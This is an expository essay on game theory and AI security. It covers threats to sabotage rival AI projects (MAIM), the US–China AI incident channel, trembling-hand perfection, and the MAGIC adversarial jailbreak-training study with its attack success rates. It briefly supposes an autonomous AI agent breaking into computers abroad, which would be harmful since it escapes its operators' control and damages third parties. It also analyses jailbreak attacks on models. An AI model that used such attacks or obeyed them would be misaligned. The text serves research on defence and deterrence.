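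Having several attackers does not raise the threshold if each bears the cost of his own search and they don't share what they find. A defence that deters the attacker with the highest vr/c will then deter the others too. But a larger group is more likely to include someone with an unusually high value or low cost, and cheap tools increase the number of attackers. Some attackers may not weigh costs at all.

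Attackers affect one another more strongly when the defender relies on retaliation. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2018) models a defender that gets only an uncertain signal of who attacked it and is worse off if it retaliates against an innocent party. If one attacker becomes more aggressive, the others do too, because the defender has more reason to suspect that attacker and less reason to retaliate against the others. A defender that deters attacks by making them more expensive avoids this problem because it doesn't need to identify the attacker.

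## Threats to sabotage a rival's AI project

A company rarely knows who is attacking its model, but governments usually know which other governments to worry about. If one state came close to building an AI far more capable than anyone else's, its rivals might try to sabotage the project, or threaten to in the hope that the threat would be enough. The state that runs the project, called the builder below, is the defender. The rival that threatens sabotage is the attacker, and it uses the threat to deter the builder.

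### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe such a standoff in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They define superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, and they expect states to see a rival's sole possession of it as a threat to their own survival. Any state that bids aggressively for AI dominance should therefore expect rivals to sabotage its project before it is finished. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stalemate in which neither side dares to strike first.

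The rival could escalate in stages, starting with covert sabotage that degrades training runs, then moving to open cyberattacks, physical strikes on data centres, and finally wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. It would escalate only if the builder continued the project.

Hendrycks and colleagues most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which a large fleet of AI systems designs the next generation without human researchers. A rival has reason to fear this because the builder's lead could become overwhelming, or the builder could lose control of the result and endanger everybody.

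For the threat to work, the rival must notice the project in time, be able to stop it, and be willing to bear the consequences. *Refining MAIM*, which David Abecassis wrote for a Machine Intelligence Research Institute series of personal views, divides these requirements further. The builder must be unable to reach its goal without crossing a red line that the rival can monitor and explain. The threatened harm must outweigh what the builder hopes to gain, and the builder's leaders must respond to costs and benefits.

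### Two inequalities

Suppose the builder gains G if its project succeeds and pays k to run it. The rival sabotages the project with probability q. An attack stops the project with probability s and does further damage D to the builder either way. If holding back gives the builder 0, the threat deters it when

q(sG + D) > G − k.

The left side is the expected loss from sabotage, and the right side is what the builder would gain if nobody interfered.

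Whether the rival would really attack depends on its own payoffs. Let C be its loss if the project succeeds, and R the cost of attacking, including the builder's retaliation. Doing nothing costs the rival C, and attacking costs it (1 − s)C + R on average. The threat is credible only if

sC > R.

Suppose the builder's success would lower the rival's payoff by 10 and sabotage works half the time. An attack then spares the rival an average loss of 5. The threat to attack is credible if retaliation would lower the rival's payoff by 4, but not if it would lower it by 6, because the rival would then be better off doing nothing.

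A credible threat can still fail to deter. Suppose the builder's prize is worth 12 and the project costs 3, so the builder gains 9 if left alone. Sabotage that can stop the project but does no other damage reduces the builder's expected gain by 6, to 3, so the builder still goes ahead. If each attack also does damage of 4, the expected loss rises to 10, which is more than the gain of 9, and the builder holds back.

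| | Retaliation costs the rival 4 | Retaliation costs the rival 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage can only stop the project | Builder proceeds, rival sabotages | Builder proceeds, rival does nothing |
| Sabotage also does damage of 4 | Builder holds back | Builder proceeds, rival does nothing |

Iskander Rehman and two colleagues at the research organisation RAND raised the problem in the top left cell. They argued that a state loses about as much by halting a project as by having it sabotaged, since the programme is gone either way. In the formula, a builder facing attacks with D = 0 risks only the money it spends. If sabotage works half the time, the builder would give up only if that sum exceeded 6, half the prize.

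Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that the threat is useful even against a builder that nothing can deter. Sabotage slows the project, and the builder has to spend resources on protection and may choose less dangerous methods to avoid provoking an attack. This is a fair defence of sabotage as a policy, but in making it they concede that the attacks would sometimes happen.

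The rival can also raise D by threatening things the builder values more than the project. Abecassis calls this a move from deterrence by denial, which makes the project likely to fail, to deterrence by punishment, which makes the builder regret it even if it succeeds. He considers punishment far more dangerous. Punishment may also be self-defeating, because a builder that has lost a power grid as well as a data centre has more reason to retaliate. If the extra damage raises the rival's loss from retaliation above 5, the threat is no longer credible.

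### Commitment and the risk of war

In the bottom right cell, the rival would gain a lot from binding itself to attack if the builder goes ahead. Doing nothing leaves it with −10 and attacking with −11, but a threat the builder believed would leave it with 0. For the commitment to hold, backing down only has to lower the rival's payoff by more than 1. A public red line drawn jointly with allies might be enough, since the rival would lose standing with them if it ignored a violation. If the builder goes ahead anyway, the commitment leaves the rival with −11 instead of −10.

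The builder can also commit. Wildeford and Delaney suggest in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that the United States could bind itself to massive retaliation against any sabotage, while hardening its projects and concealing their progress, though they admit this would be risky. Without such a commitment, the builder's threat to retaliate may be as empty as the rival's threat to attack, because retaliation wouldn't restore the project. The rival, reasoning by backward induction, would then expect little retaliation and could attack more freely. If both sides bind themselves, they end up with the sabotage and retaliation that each hoped to avoid, much as Schelling's buyer and seller lose the sale when both have committed to a price.

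The rival could also use Schelling's "threat that leaves something to chance". It would take steps that might start a war, such as a series of increasingly open cyberattacks, and leave the builder to decide how much of that risk to accept. The rival can make this threat even if it would prefer the builder's success to a war.

Suppose a war would leave either side 50 worse off than giving in. The builder stands to gain 9 by continuing and winning, so it will accept a risk of war of up to 9/(9 + 50), or about 15%. The rival stands to save 10 and will accept up to 10/(10 + 50), or about 17%. The builder should therefore give in first, but the two limits differ by less than two percentage points. Neither government would know the other's limit that precisely, and each might think its own was higher.

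### Mutual sabotage in Root's models

In the RAND paper *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) models a race between the United States and China towards AGI, meaning AI that can do roughly what people can. Root begins with a prisoner's dilemma that the two countries play once. Mutual cooperation would bring the highest economic growth, but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage. The following invented payoffs, with the American payoff first, have the structure of a prisoner's dilemma.

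| | China cooperates | China sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| United States cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| United States sabotages | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each country's payoff is 1 higher if it sabotages than if it cooperates, whatever the other does, so both attack. MAIM is supposed to prevent attacks by making each side afraid of them, but a threat can't influence either country in this game. They move simultaneously and only once, so neither can make its restraint depend on the other's.

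Root then adds repeated play, the possibility of pre-emptive strikes and the "wonder weapons" that a breakthrough might bring, and finds that each makes competition and instability worse. The result for repetition is surprising because repetition is the textbook way to sustain cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma. Let w be the probability of another round, and suppose each country cooperates until the other sabotages it, then sabotages forever. Continued cooperation brings 3/(1 − w) in total. Sabotaging now brings 4, then 1 in each later round, for a total of 4 + w/(1 − w). Cooperation is at least as good when w is 1/3 or more.

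This solution relies on later punishment, which a decisive weapon could prevent. If a country that sabotages first gains a lasting advantage worth 12 and the game ends there, it has reason to cooperate only when the total value of cooperating, 3/(1 − w), is at least 12, which requires w to be at least 3/4. The closer the two countries think they are to the end of the game, the less the prospect of future losses deters them from sabotage.

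In Root's last extension, the danger both countries face from misuse, loss of control or the spread of the technology could make cooperation possible. Suppose this danger lowers each country's payoff in the table by 2 whenever either one sabotages. Sabotaging a cooperative rival then yields 2 instead of 4, which is less than the 3 from cooperating, so mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium. Mutual sabotage also remains an equilibrium, at −1 each, because a country that cooperates alone gets −2.

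Which equilibrium the countries reach depends on what each expects the other to do. If a country thinks the other will cooperate with probability p, its expected payoff is 5p − 2 from cooperating and 3p − 1 from sabotaging, so it cooperates if p is at least one half. Pre-emption raises this threshold to two thirds if being caught by surprise lowers a lone cooperator's payoff by a further 1.

It therefore matters which game the two countries are playing. Talks that only change expectations cannot help in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, but can help when shared danger has changed the payoffs. *The AI race is not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post, criticizes most discussion for taking the dilemma for granted.

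*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic about shared danger. In its model, countries race even when they expect to lose by it, because they expect to lose more by coming second. If leading is worth −2 and following −5, each country would prefer that nobody raced but tries to lead once it expects a race. The paper concludes that voluntary pauses are unlikely to work because they don't change these payoffs. This is a good argument against relying on a pause alone, but if both countries prefer a joint halt to leading, a way to verify the halt might be enough.

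### Red lines and hidden progress

A nuclear attack is easy to recognise, but AI research advances by small steps. Wildeford and Delaney warn of "salami slicing", as does Abecassis, where a builder approaches its goal so gradually that no single step seems to justify an attack.

The credibility condition shows when salami slicing works. Suppose the project has ten steps, each of which permanently adds 1 to the rival's loss, and an attack can prevent only the steps still to come. Sabotage succeeds half the time, and attempting it adds 4 to the rival's loss. Before the first step, an attack prevents a loss of 5 on average. After two steps it prevents 4, no more than it adds, so the threat is no longer credible. The rival would therefore have to attack early, when it has the least evidence of danger. But if all the harm comes with the final step, an attack prevents an average loss of 5 at any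 point before then, and salami slicing gains the builder nothing.

Hendrycks and Khoja expect something closer to the second case, since they think a recursion could turn a small lead into a huge one. They propose starting a recursion as the red line. Abecassis replies that a recursion might run too fast for anyone to detect it and respond in time. He adds that general progress in programming also brings a model closer to automating research, and that developers can't reliably predict what their next model will do. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections give a recursion months or years to produce superintelligence, and that inspections could support an earlier red line if a recursion turns out to be faster. Nobody has observed a full recursion, so this disagreement rests on forecasts.

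They also argue that a vague red line can still deter. American generals have hinted that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has taken down the US power grid. This is weak evidence, since other states may have had many other reasons to leave the grid alone. The comparison is also imperfect, because a blackout is a distinct event and the automation of research is a matter of degree.

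Monitoring is a separate problem. Wildeford and Delaney point out that a builder could hide its data centres, and that outsiders may misjudge a model's abilities even when they can see the buildings. In the earlier example, where sabotage also does damage of 4, the builder gains 9 from proceeding and has an expected loss of 10q, where q is the probability that the rival catches the project in time. To deter the builder, the rival must therefore catch more than 90% of dangerous projects in time.

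False alarms also weaken deterrence, because the builder has less reason to comply with a threat if it may be attacked anyway. If the rival catches 95% of dangerous projects, the builder's expected payoff from proceeding is −0.5, which should be enough to stop it. But if the rival also attacks one in five builders that have held back, doing damage of 4 each time, the expected payoff from holding back is −0.8, and proceeding is the better choice.

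Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the threat of sabotage will give states the leverage to demand inspections. Abecassis calls this circular, since a rival must see the project to make a credible threat, but needs the threat to see the project. Ordinary spying could weaken this objection by giving the rival an initial view. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that security at most AI laboratories is lax enough for well-resourced states to obtain their information. They also argue that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, whether or not states adopted their proposals.

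### Dispersed computing and fast recovery

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that sabotage would stop a determined builder, who could spread training over many sites, move it after an attack or put it underground. Suppose the rival loses 10 if the project succeeds, and a strike disables any one site with probability 80%. Attacking a single-site project then prevents an expected loss of 8. If the builder has five sites and could finish the project at any of them, all five strikes must succeed. If the strikes are independent, that happens with probability 0.8⁵, or about 33%, and the attack prevents an expected loss of only 3.3. If attacking lowers the rival's payoff by 4, it is worthwhile against one site but not against five, so the threat to attack the dispersed project isn't credible.

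Protection can be worth its cost in the same way. In the example where the builder holds back, suppose it could spend another 2 to cut the chance of successful sabotage from one half to one quarter. An attack would then save the rival only 2.5 at a cost of 4, so the rival would do nothing, and the builder would get 12 − 5 = 7 instead of 0.

This is why, under MAIM, states are not supposed to harden their projects. A reply under Wildeford and Delaney's article suggests that states that value mutual vulnerability might agree to keep their computing centralised. Hendrycks and Khoja add that protection would take much time and effort and make the project less competitive, and that frontier AI data centres are too large and give off too much heat to go underground easily. They also think rivals would treat a fortified project as proof of hostile intent. A rival that saw the protection being built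 would have a strong reason to attack before it was complete, so this period could be more dangerous than having either no protection or full protection.

Mazarr, one of the RAND critics, argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that the basic threat isn't credible because neither country could carry out the necessary strikes without nuclear weapons. He recommends restraint, assurance and resilience instead.

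Even a successful attack may only cause a delay. Abecassis notes that developers monitor training closely and can go back to the last good copy of a model. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In the war games Abecassis has seen, no attack halted development. Both countries often sabotaged each other covertly and carried on more slowly, which is the outcome in the top left cell of the first table.

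Delaying the builder can still be worthwhile. If each attack lowers the rival's payoff by 4 and sets the builder back a year, a rival that needs two years to catch up gives up 8 to avoid a loss of 10. One that needs three years would give up 12 and should not start. Hendrycks and Khoja are more optimistic, since they believe powerful states could block the supply of advanced chips for months or years. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), however, raises the possibility that better AI surveillance may make covert attacks increasingly infeasible. A rival that could no longer attack in secret would have to start higher up the escalation ladder, where retaliation is more damaging.

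### How far the comparison with nuclear weapons holds

Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make nuclear deterrence work and find that MAIM lacks most of them. In nuclear deterrence, for example, a country under attack knows who launched the missiles, can almost certainly strike back, and can be nearly sure that its own missiles will get through.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these are conditions for retaliation, and MAIM depends on pre-emption. The rival attacks a project because it fears what the project will produce, so it doesn't need to survive a first strike or work out who attacked it. This answers the objection about attribution only for the rival. The builder still needs to know who sabotaged it before it can retaliate. If it can't tell, R falls and the threat becomes more credible, but the builder may also blame the wrong country.

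The more serious objection is that the builder can deter the sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, under which a sufficiently damaging cyberattack might bring a nuclear response. Hendrycks and Khoja use the same kind of warning to argue that vague threats work. If such warnings work, they also protect American AI projects, because they raise R for any country considering sabotage.

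Critics also question the size of the stakes. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that building AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because a state would still have to turn the technology into wealth and power. If the rival would lose 6 instead of 10 from the builder's success, sabotage that works half the time saves it 3 on average, so its threat is empty even if it would lose only 4 to retaliation. The builder would probably gain less too, so it would have less reason to race. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk*, want the United States to become more resilient and better able to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, rather than to restrict the pace of progress. The country would then lose less from a rival's success and have less need for sabotage.

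### The US–China channel for AI incidents

In September 2026, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States and China announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI (2026)*, a ChinaTechNews report, quotes both governments' announcements. The main difference is that the American one uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". Neither quoted passage mentions red lines, inspections or limits on development.

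*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying in November that the two countries also expect to share methods for testing advanced models before release. The alert channel between them was still under development on 12 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026).

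In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo says one likely reason to use the channel is an autonomous AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. Both governments would first need domestic rules that make companies report such incidents, and would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be to warrant using the channel. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the summit's limited results may be close to the most the present relationship allows.

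Such a channel could prevent an accident from looking like sabotage. Suppose one in five intrusions by AI agents is deliberate, and governments warn each other of 80% of accidents but only 10% of deliberate attacks, since a warning would help the victim stop the attack. The probability that an intrusion was deliberate then falls from 20% to about 3% if a warning arrives and rises to about 53% if none does. The channel would therefore reduce suspicion after most accidents, but a government that was slow to notice what its own companies' agents had done would come under more suspicion than it does today.

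## Trembling-hand perfection: defences that hold when a player errs

Governments want a channel for AI incidents because some intrusions will be accidents. Nash equilibrium doesn't account for accidents, so a defence can be part of an equilibrium and still fail badly the first time an attacker does something unexpected. In 1975 Selten proposed a test for this weakness, which assumes that every player occasionally makes every possible move by mistake, as if with a trembling hand. The test checks whether each player's strategy remains a best response as these mistakes become rarer.

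### Selten's definition

Marchesi and Gatti (2021), in *Trembling-Hand Perfection and Correlation in Sequential Games*, state the definition using perturbed games. A perturbed game is the original game with one extra rule: a player must choose each available move a with at least some small probability η(a) > 0. Within that rule, players still do as well as they can. A pair of strategies is a trembling-hand perfect equilibrium of the original game if

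- there is a sequence of perturbed games in which every η(a) shrinks to zero, and
- the pair is a limit of Nash equilibria of those perturbed games.

Every such limit is also a Nash equilibrium of the original game, because a player who could gain by changing strategy in the limit could also gain by making nearly the same change when mistakes were rare enough. The definition therefore only removes equilibria, and at least one always remains if the game is finite and the players remember what they have done.

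Suppose a company chooses between two filters and an attacker chooses between two attacks, neither seeing the other's choice. The game is zero-sum, and the table gives the company's loss.

| | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| Attack 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Attack 2 | 0 | 0.5 |

Attack 1 gives the attacker a higher payoff than his alternatives against either filter, so he uses it in every Nash equilibrium. Both filters do equally well against attack 1, so the defender can use either one in a Nash equilibrium.

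If the attacker uses attack 2 by mistake with probability η, the company's average loss is 1 − η with filter A and 1 − η/2 with filter B. When η is 1%, these losses are 0.99 and 0.995. The difference is small, but A is better for every η above zero, so in each perturbed game the company uses B only with the minimum probability required. As the minimum probabilities shrink to zero, so does the probability of using B, so only A is trembling-hand perfect.

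Filter B is weakly dominated, meaning it never does better than A and sometimes does worse. Marchesi and Gatti note that trembles in games of this simple form rule out weakly dominated strategies. With two players they rule out nothing else, so the company doesn't need to calculate any limits. It only has to check whether another filter, or a mix of filters, does at least as well against every attack and better against at least one.

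### Which mistakes to allow for

Selten's definition requires only one suitable sequence of perturbed games, so several equilibria can satisfy it. Suppose there is a third attack, and the company chooses between filter A and a new filter C.

| | Filter A | Filter C |
|---|---|---|
| Attack 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Attack 2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Attack 3 | 0.5 | 0 |

If attack 2 is the commoner mistake, A is better, and if attack 3 is, C is better. Both filters are therefore perfect.

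Roger Myerson's proper equilibrium, from 1978, narrows the choice by assuming that players make a mistake much less often if it loses them more. Against filter A, attack 3 still brings the attacker 0.5 while attack 2 brings nothing, so attack 3 is the smaller mistake and much more common. The company should then use C, but if it does, the same reasoning leads back to A. In the only proper equilibrium, the company chooses each filter half the time and loses 0.25 whichever mistake the attacker makes. Marchesi, Farina and colleagues (2018), in *Quasi-Perfect Stackelberg Equilibrium*, object that this assumes a very specific pattern of mistakes, which may have little justification. An attacker who has misunderstood how a filter works could easily make the worst mistake first.

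Subgame perfection, Selten's earlier test, can't distinguish filter A from filter B, because both sides move at once. But both tests rule out a company's empty threat to shut down its whole service after an attack. Under trembling-hand perfection, an attacker who meant to stay out attacks by mistake with probability η. The company's expected payoff is then −50η if it plans to shut down and −5η if it plans to repair, so planning to repair is better.

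In longer games a player may also have to allow for his own mistakes. Suppose an operator sees a suspicious session and can close it now, which is worth 1, or keep watching and close it later. Watching is worth 1 if the attacker reveals nothing and 2 if he reveals his method by mistake, but 0 if the operator then forgets to close the session. If the attacker makes his mistake with probability 1% and the operator forgets with probability 2%, watching is worth 0.98 × 1.01 ≈ 0.99, so the operator should close the session now. An operator that ignored its own future mistakes would value watching at 1.01 and wait.

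Selten's definition allows for a player's own mistakes as well as the opponent's, while quasi-perfect equilibrium, which Eric van Damme introduced in 1984, allows only for the opponent's. Marchesi and colleagues find van Damme's version more reasonable because Selten's can justify a weakly dominated plan, such as closing the session early in this example. But for a company with tired reviewers, it seems sensible to allow for its own mistakes too.

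### Profiting from a mistake, or suffering from it

In a zero-sum game, a Nash defence guarantees the value of the game against everything the attacker might do, including his mistakes. Filter B never loses more than 1, but when the attacker mistakenly chooses attack 2, B lets him keep half of what he could have had. Kroer, Farina and Sandholm (2017), in *Smoothing Method for Approximate Extensive-Form Perfect Equilibrium*, point out that a Nash strategy may give back everything it has gained from an opponent's big mistake. In their small example, a player forgoes a payoff of 5 this way. Libratus and DeepStack, two poker programs built to approximate Nash equilibria, beat professional players despite this weakness.

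A program that computes an approximate equilibrium can also play badly in positions it almost never reaches, because mistakes there barely affect how close it is to equilibrium. Kroer and colleagues made both players choose every move with at least a small fixed probability, and the program then played much better in these positions without taking noticeably longer to converge. A developer training a language model could similarly add training prompts that its current attacking model would never write.

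In a general-sum game the damage can be much worse. Suppose that with attack 1 the attacker gains 3 and the company loses 1, whichever filter it uses. Attack 2 achieves nothing against filter A, but against filter B the attacker gains 1 and the company loses 10. The attacker always prefers attack 1, so the company loses 1 with either filter and B is still a Nash defence. But if he uses attack 2 by mistake against B, the company loses ten times as much as in equilibrium. If attack 2 occurs 1% of the time, the company loses 1.09 on average with B and 0.99 with A.

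Nash equilibrium restricts the defender's response to an unused attack only as far as necessary to keep the attacker from switching to it. In a zero-sum game, that also protects the defender, because an attack that gains the attacker no more than his equilibrium strategy does the defender no more harm. When their interests aren't exactly opposed, an attack that doesn't tempt the attacker can still be a disaster for the defender. Such an attack can happen by mistake, or because one attacker wants something slightly different from what the defender assumed.

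### Replies to prompts that nobody sends

None of these studies of refinements applies trembling-hand perfection by name to attacks on AI systems. *MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) comes close by using subgame perfection. Its method trains one language model to disguise requests and another to answer them safely. The paper requires the defending model's reply to be a best response to every prompt, including prompts the attacker would not send.

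Their theorem assumes that for every prompt the defender has a refusal or some other safe reply with a score of at least 0, and that unsafe replies score below 0. The proof takes one prompt at a time:

1. Let M be the highest score that any reply to this prompt can get. Since a safe reply scores at least 0, M is at least 0.
2. The defender could always give the best reply, so a best response must average M.
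3. No reply scores more than M. The average can equal M only if every reply that the defender ever gives to this prompt scores exactly M.

Every reply is therefore safe. The proof does not depend on the attacker's payoff, so unlike Self-RedTeam's theorem, it also holds in general-sum games. It also establishes more than Wen and colleagues claim. A model that refuses a harmless question scores less than M if a helpful answer would score more, so refusing everything is not subgame-perfect unless refusal is always among the best replies.

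Small trembles over prompts also rule out the case that Self-RedTeam's guarantee about averages allowed, where a model answers some unused prompt helpfully half the time, for +1, and harmfully half the time, for −1. If the attacker sends that prompt by mistake with probability η, the half-and-half model and a model that refuses both earn 0 from these mistakes. A model that always answers helpfully earns η, so it does better however small η is. In the perturbed game the defender must still give the harmful answer with some minimum probability, but that probability goes to zero in the limit.

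Trembles and subgame perfection lead to the same result here because the defender sees the whole prompt, so each prompt starts a subgame. This is not quite true in MAGIC's actual training, where the score also depends on whether the original request behind the prompt was harmful, and the defender doesn't see that request. If a prompt could have come from either a harmful or a harmless request, the defender can't tell which. The prompt then doesn't start a subgame, and subgame perfection in the strict sense adds no restriction on the reply.

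Trembling-hand perfection still applies. Wen and colleagues give 1 point for a safe reply and take away 1 for an unsafe one. They add half a point if the defender correctly refuses or correctly complies, and subtract half a point otherwise. Let b be the probability that the prompt came from a harmful request. The expected scores are then

- 0.5 + b for a refusal,
- 1.5 − b for a harmless answer, and
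- −0.5 − b for a harmful answer.

A harmful answer is worse than a refusal for every value of b. Trembles give every prompt some chance of arriving, so they rule out a harmful answer to any prompt. They don't determine whether the model should refuse or help. The model should refuse if b is above one half, but for a prompt that arrives only by mistake, b depends on which mistakes the attacker makes more often.

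Language models also tremble in a more literal way, because they normally draw each word at random. Every possible word has some probability, however small, unless the developer cuts off the unlikely ones. Without that cutoff, every harmful reply remains possible, so the model cannot satisfy the theorem exactly. These slips don't matter in Selten's limit, but they do matter against an attacker who can try thousands of times and pick the prompts on which the model slips most often.

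### How close MAGIC comes to its theorem

MAGIC uses separate networks for the attacker and the defender. The attacker first learns from examples of disguised requests. The two models then take turns, 15 training steps at a time, each learning against a frozen copy of the other. Alternating this way can cycle or stop short of the equilibrium, and Wen and colleagues describe it as an approximation.

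The table shows attack success rates in per cent for the Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. AutoDAN-Turbo is another automated attack, and the other names appeared earlier in the tests of Self-RedTeam and AdvGame.

| Attack | Original model | Self-RedTeam | MAGIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak | 70.1 | 44.2 | 19.8 |
| GCG | 43.9 | 22.5 | 11.3 |
| PAIR | 44.4 | 31.9 | 25.3 |
| TAP | 63.8 | 40.0 | 35.6 |
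| AutoDAN-Turbo | 75.0 | 66.9 | 54.7 |
| X-Teaming | 94.9 | 89.9 | 85.4 |

MAGIC does better than Self-RedTeam in every row, but at the theorem's equilibrium the last column would be all zeros, at least for single-prompt attacks. The multi-turn attack, X-Teaming, makes up to ten attempts at each request and counts as successful if any of them works. Even counting each attempt separately, 43.0% succeed, down from 50.7% for the original model.

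Wen and colleagues report that the contest between their two models gradually settled into an equilibrium. They base this on 320 harmful requests, for which they matched attackers and defenders from different stages of training. The table contradicts them, since TAP still gets past the trained defender more than a third of the time, so only the contest between those two particular networks settled.

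The tests also can't confirm that the guarantee holds for every reply the model might give, which is the feature that distinguishes this theorem from Self-RedTeam's. In the main safety tests, the model always chose the most likely next word instead of sampling at random. A model that would answer some prompt harmfully one time in four when sampling could easily look perfectly safe in such a test. Checking the stronger guarantee would require sampling many random replies to each prompt.

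The measured failure rate also depends on the judge. On HarmBench's undisguised requests, the MAGIC model failed 1.9% of the time according to Qwen3Guard, which also supplied its training scores. In a separate test with GPT-4o as judge, it failed 13.4% of the time. The original model's rates under the two judges were almost the same, at 25.0% and 25.6%. Part of the improvement may therefore come from learning Qwen3Guard's criteria. This can't fully explain the gap between judges, because Self-RedTeam, which trained with a different judge, shows a similar one (4.7% and 19.4%).

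Wen and colleagues removed parts of the game to find out what it contributes. The figures are again percentages for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The last column shows how often the model answered harmless requests worded to look suspicious.

| Training | WildJailbreak attacks that succeed | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70.1 | 99.2 |
| Plain harmful requests, no attacker | 12.7 | 49.6 |
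| Attacker trained beforehand, then frozen | 12.7 | 91.6 |
| Attacker without special preparation | 8.0 | 87.6 |
| Full MAGIC | 19.8 | 96.8 |

The full game produced the least safe of the four trained models, but that model also refused the fewest harmless requests. This suggests that a well-prepared attacker that keeps learning mainly helps the defender tell harmful requests from harmless ones. The benefit is less clear in the larger, 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. MAGIC cut the success rate of WildJailbreak attacks on it from 58.3% to 7.6%, but the model also answered fewer of the harmless requests in another test, XSTest (88.8%, down from 93.6%), and its win rate in a general comparison of answer quality fell from 38.1% to 31.0%.

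Trembles can be arbitrarily small in a limit argument, but their size matters in training. With batches of 64 prompts and about 200 steps, the defender learned from at most about 13,000 prompts, so almost any prompt from a real attacker will be new to it.

### Ties in the inspection game

Commitment makes small errors more important, because a leader's best commitment often leaves the follower indifferent. In the inspection game, the attacker is indifferent when the operator reviews exactly half the sessions. The operator then gets −0.5 if the attacker stays out and −5.5 if he makes an attempt.

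The usual solution, called a strong Stackelberg equilibrium, assumes that the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour, so the operator reviews exactly half the sessions and gets −0.5. A weak Stackelberg equilibrium assumes that the follower breaks ties against the leader. None exists in this game, because the operator has no best review rate. Lowering the rate from 51% to 50.1% to 50.01% saves a little money each time, but at exactly 50% the operator's payoff drops to −5.5.

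An operator that means to review half the sessions but falls slightly short has the same problem. One extra percentage point of reviews lowers its payoff by 0.01 on average, while dropping just below one half lowers it by about 5. If staff shortages can pull the true rate three points below the target, a target of 54% keeps the rate above one half with little loss in payoff.

Mistakes by the attacker matter less here. If he attempts misuse by accident in 1% of sessions, the operator's expected loss at a review rate of just over half rises from about 0.5 to about 0.55. Reviewing more sessions lowers that loss only if accidental attempts exceed 10%, a rate that hardly counts as a tremble.

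### Why the usual Stackelberg equilibria fail the test

In the inspection game the optimistic assumption does little harm, because the operator can make staying out strictly better by reviewing slightly more. *Trembling-Hand Perfection in Extensive-Form Games with Commitment* (Farina, Marchesi and colleagues, 2018) gives a game in which no such adjustment works. Its payoffs could describe a company that promises to pay people who report flaws in its model. Knowing this promise, someone who has found a flaw moves first and chooses whether to report it.

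| | Company's payoff | Finder's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| He keeps the flaw to himself | 1 | 1 |
| He reports it and the company pays | 10 | 1 |
| He reports it and the company fails to pay | 0 | 0 |

If the company commits to paying every time, the finder gets 1 whether he reports the flaw or keeps it. In the strong equilibrium he breaks this tie by reporting, which gives the company 10. But if the company fails to pay with any probability ε above zero, however small, reporting is worth only 1 − ε to him, so he keeps the flaw and the company gets 1. As ε approaches zero, the company's payoff stays near 1 instead of approaching 10, so the limit of the strong equilibria is not a strong equilibrium of the original game.

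The pessimistic version can fail in a similar way. In another example, the follower can hurt the leader without lowering his own payoff, but only by making two moves in a row. A slip at the second move would lower his payoff, so once he allows for that slip, he prefers the move that helps the leader.

Farina and colleagues show that the trouble comes from fixing the tie-breaking rule in advance. They define a Stackelberg equilibrium more broadly, as a commitment that is optimal for the leader under some rule for breaking the follower's ties, together with the follower's best response under that rule. They prove that whenever mistakes shrink to zero, the limit of such equilibria is also an equilibrium in this broader sense. In the example, the limit is the equilibrium in which an indifferent finder keeps the flaw.

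A real company would pay more. If the reward is worth 1.1 to the finder, he will report the flaw as long as the chance of not being paid is below about 9%.

Like Nash equilibria, Stackelberg equilibria can also leave the leader's plans unconstrained off the equilibrium path. In another of Farina and colleagues' games, the leader can take a safe payoff of 5 or let the follower move. The follower's best move gives the leader 10. If he makes the other move by mistake, the leader chooses between 0 and 1. An ordinary Stackelberg equilibrium allows the leader to plan to take the 0, because the leader never expects to carry out that plan. If the follower might tremble, the leader must plan to take the 1.

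Marchesi and colleagues build that requirement into the definition of a quasi-perfect Stackelberg equilibrium. The leader's commitment must be optimal at every point where it might have to act, allowing for the follower's future mistakes but not its own. The follower allows only for the leader's mistakes. Every such equilibrium is also a Stackelberg equilibrium in Farina and colleagues' broad sense. Marchesi and colleagues' algorithm can find approximate solutions for games with thousands of decision points, far fewer than the prompts a language model accepts.

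### Attacks that the defender cannot induce

In *On the Inducibility of Stackelberg Equilibrium for Security Games*, Guo, Gan and colleagues (2018) ask how often a defender relies on a tie it can't break. They call a target inducible if some defence makes it the attacker's only best choice. In one example, a single guard protects either targets 1, 2 and 3 together or target 4 alone.

| Target | Attacker's payoff, unguarded / guarded | Defender's payoff, unguarded / guarded |
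|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 / −1 | −1 / 1 |
| 2 | 2 / −2 | 0 / 100 |
| 3 | 3 / −3 | −2 / 2 |
| 4 | 4 / −8 | −3 / 30 |

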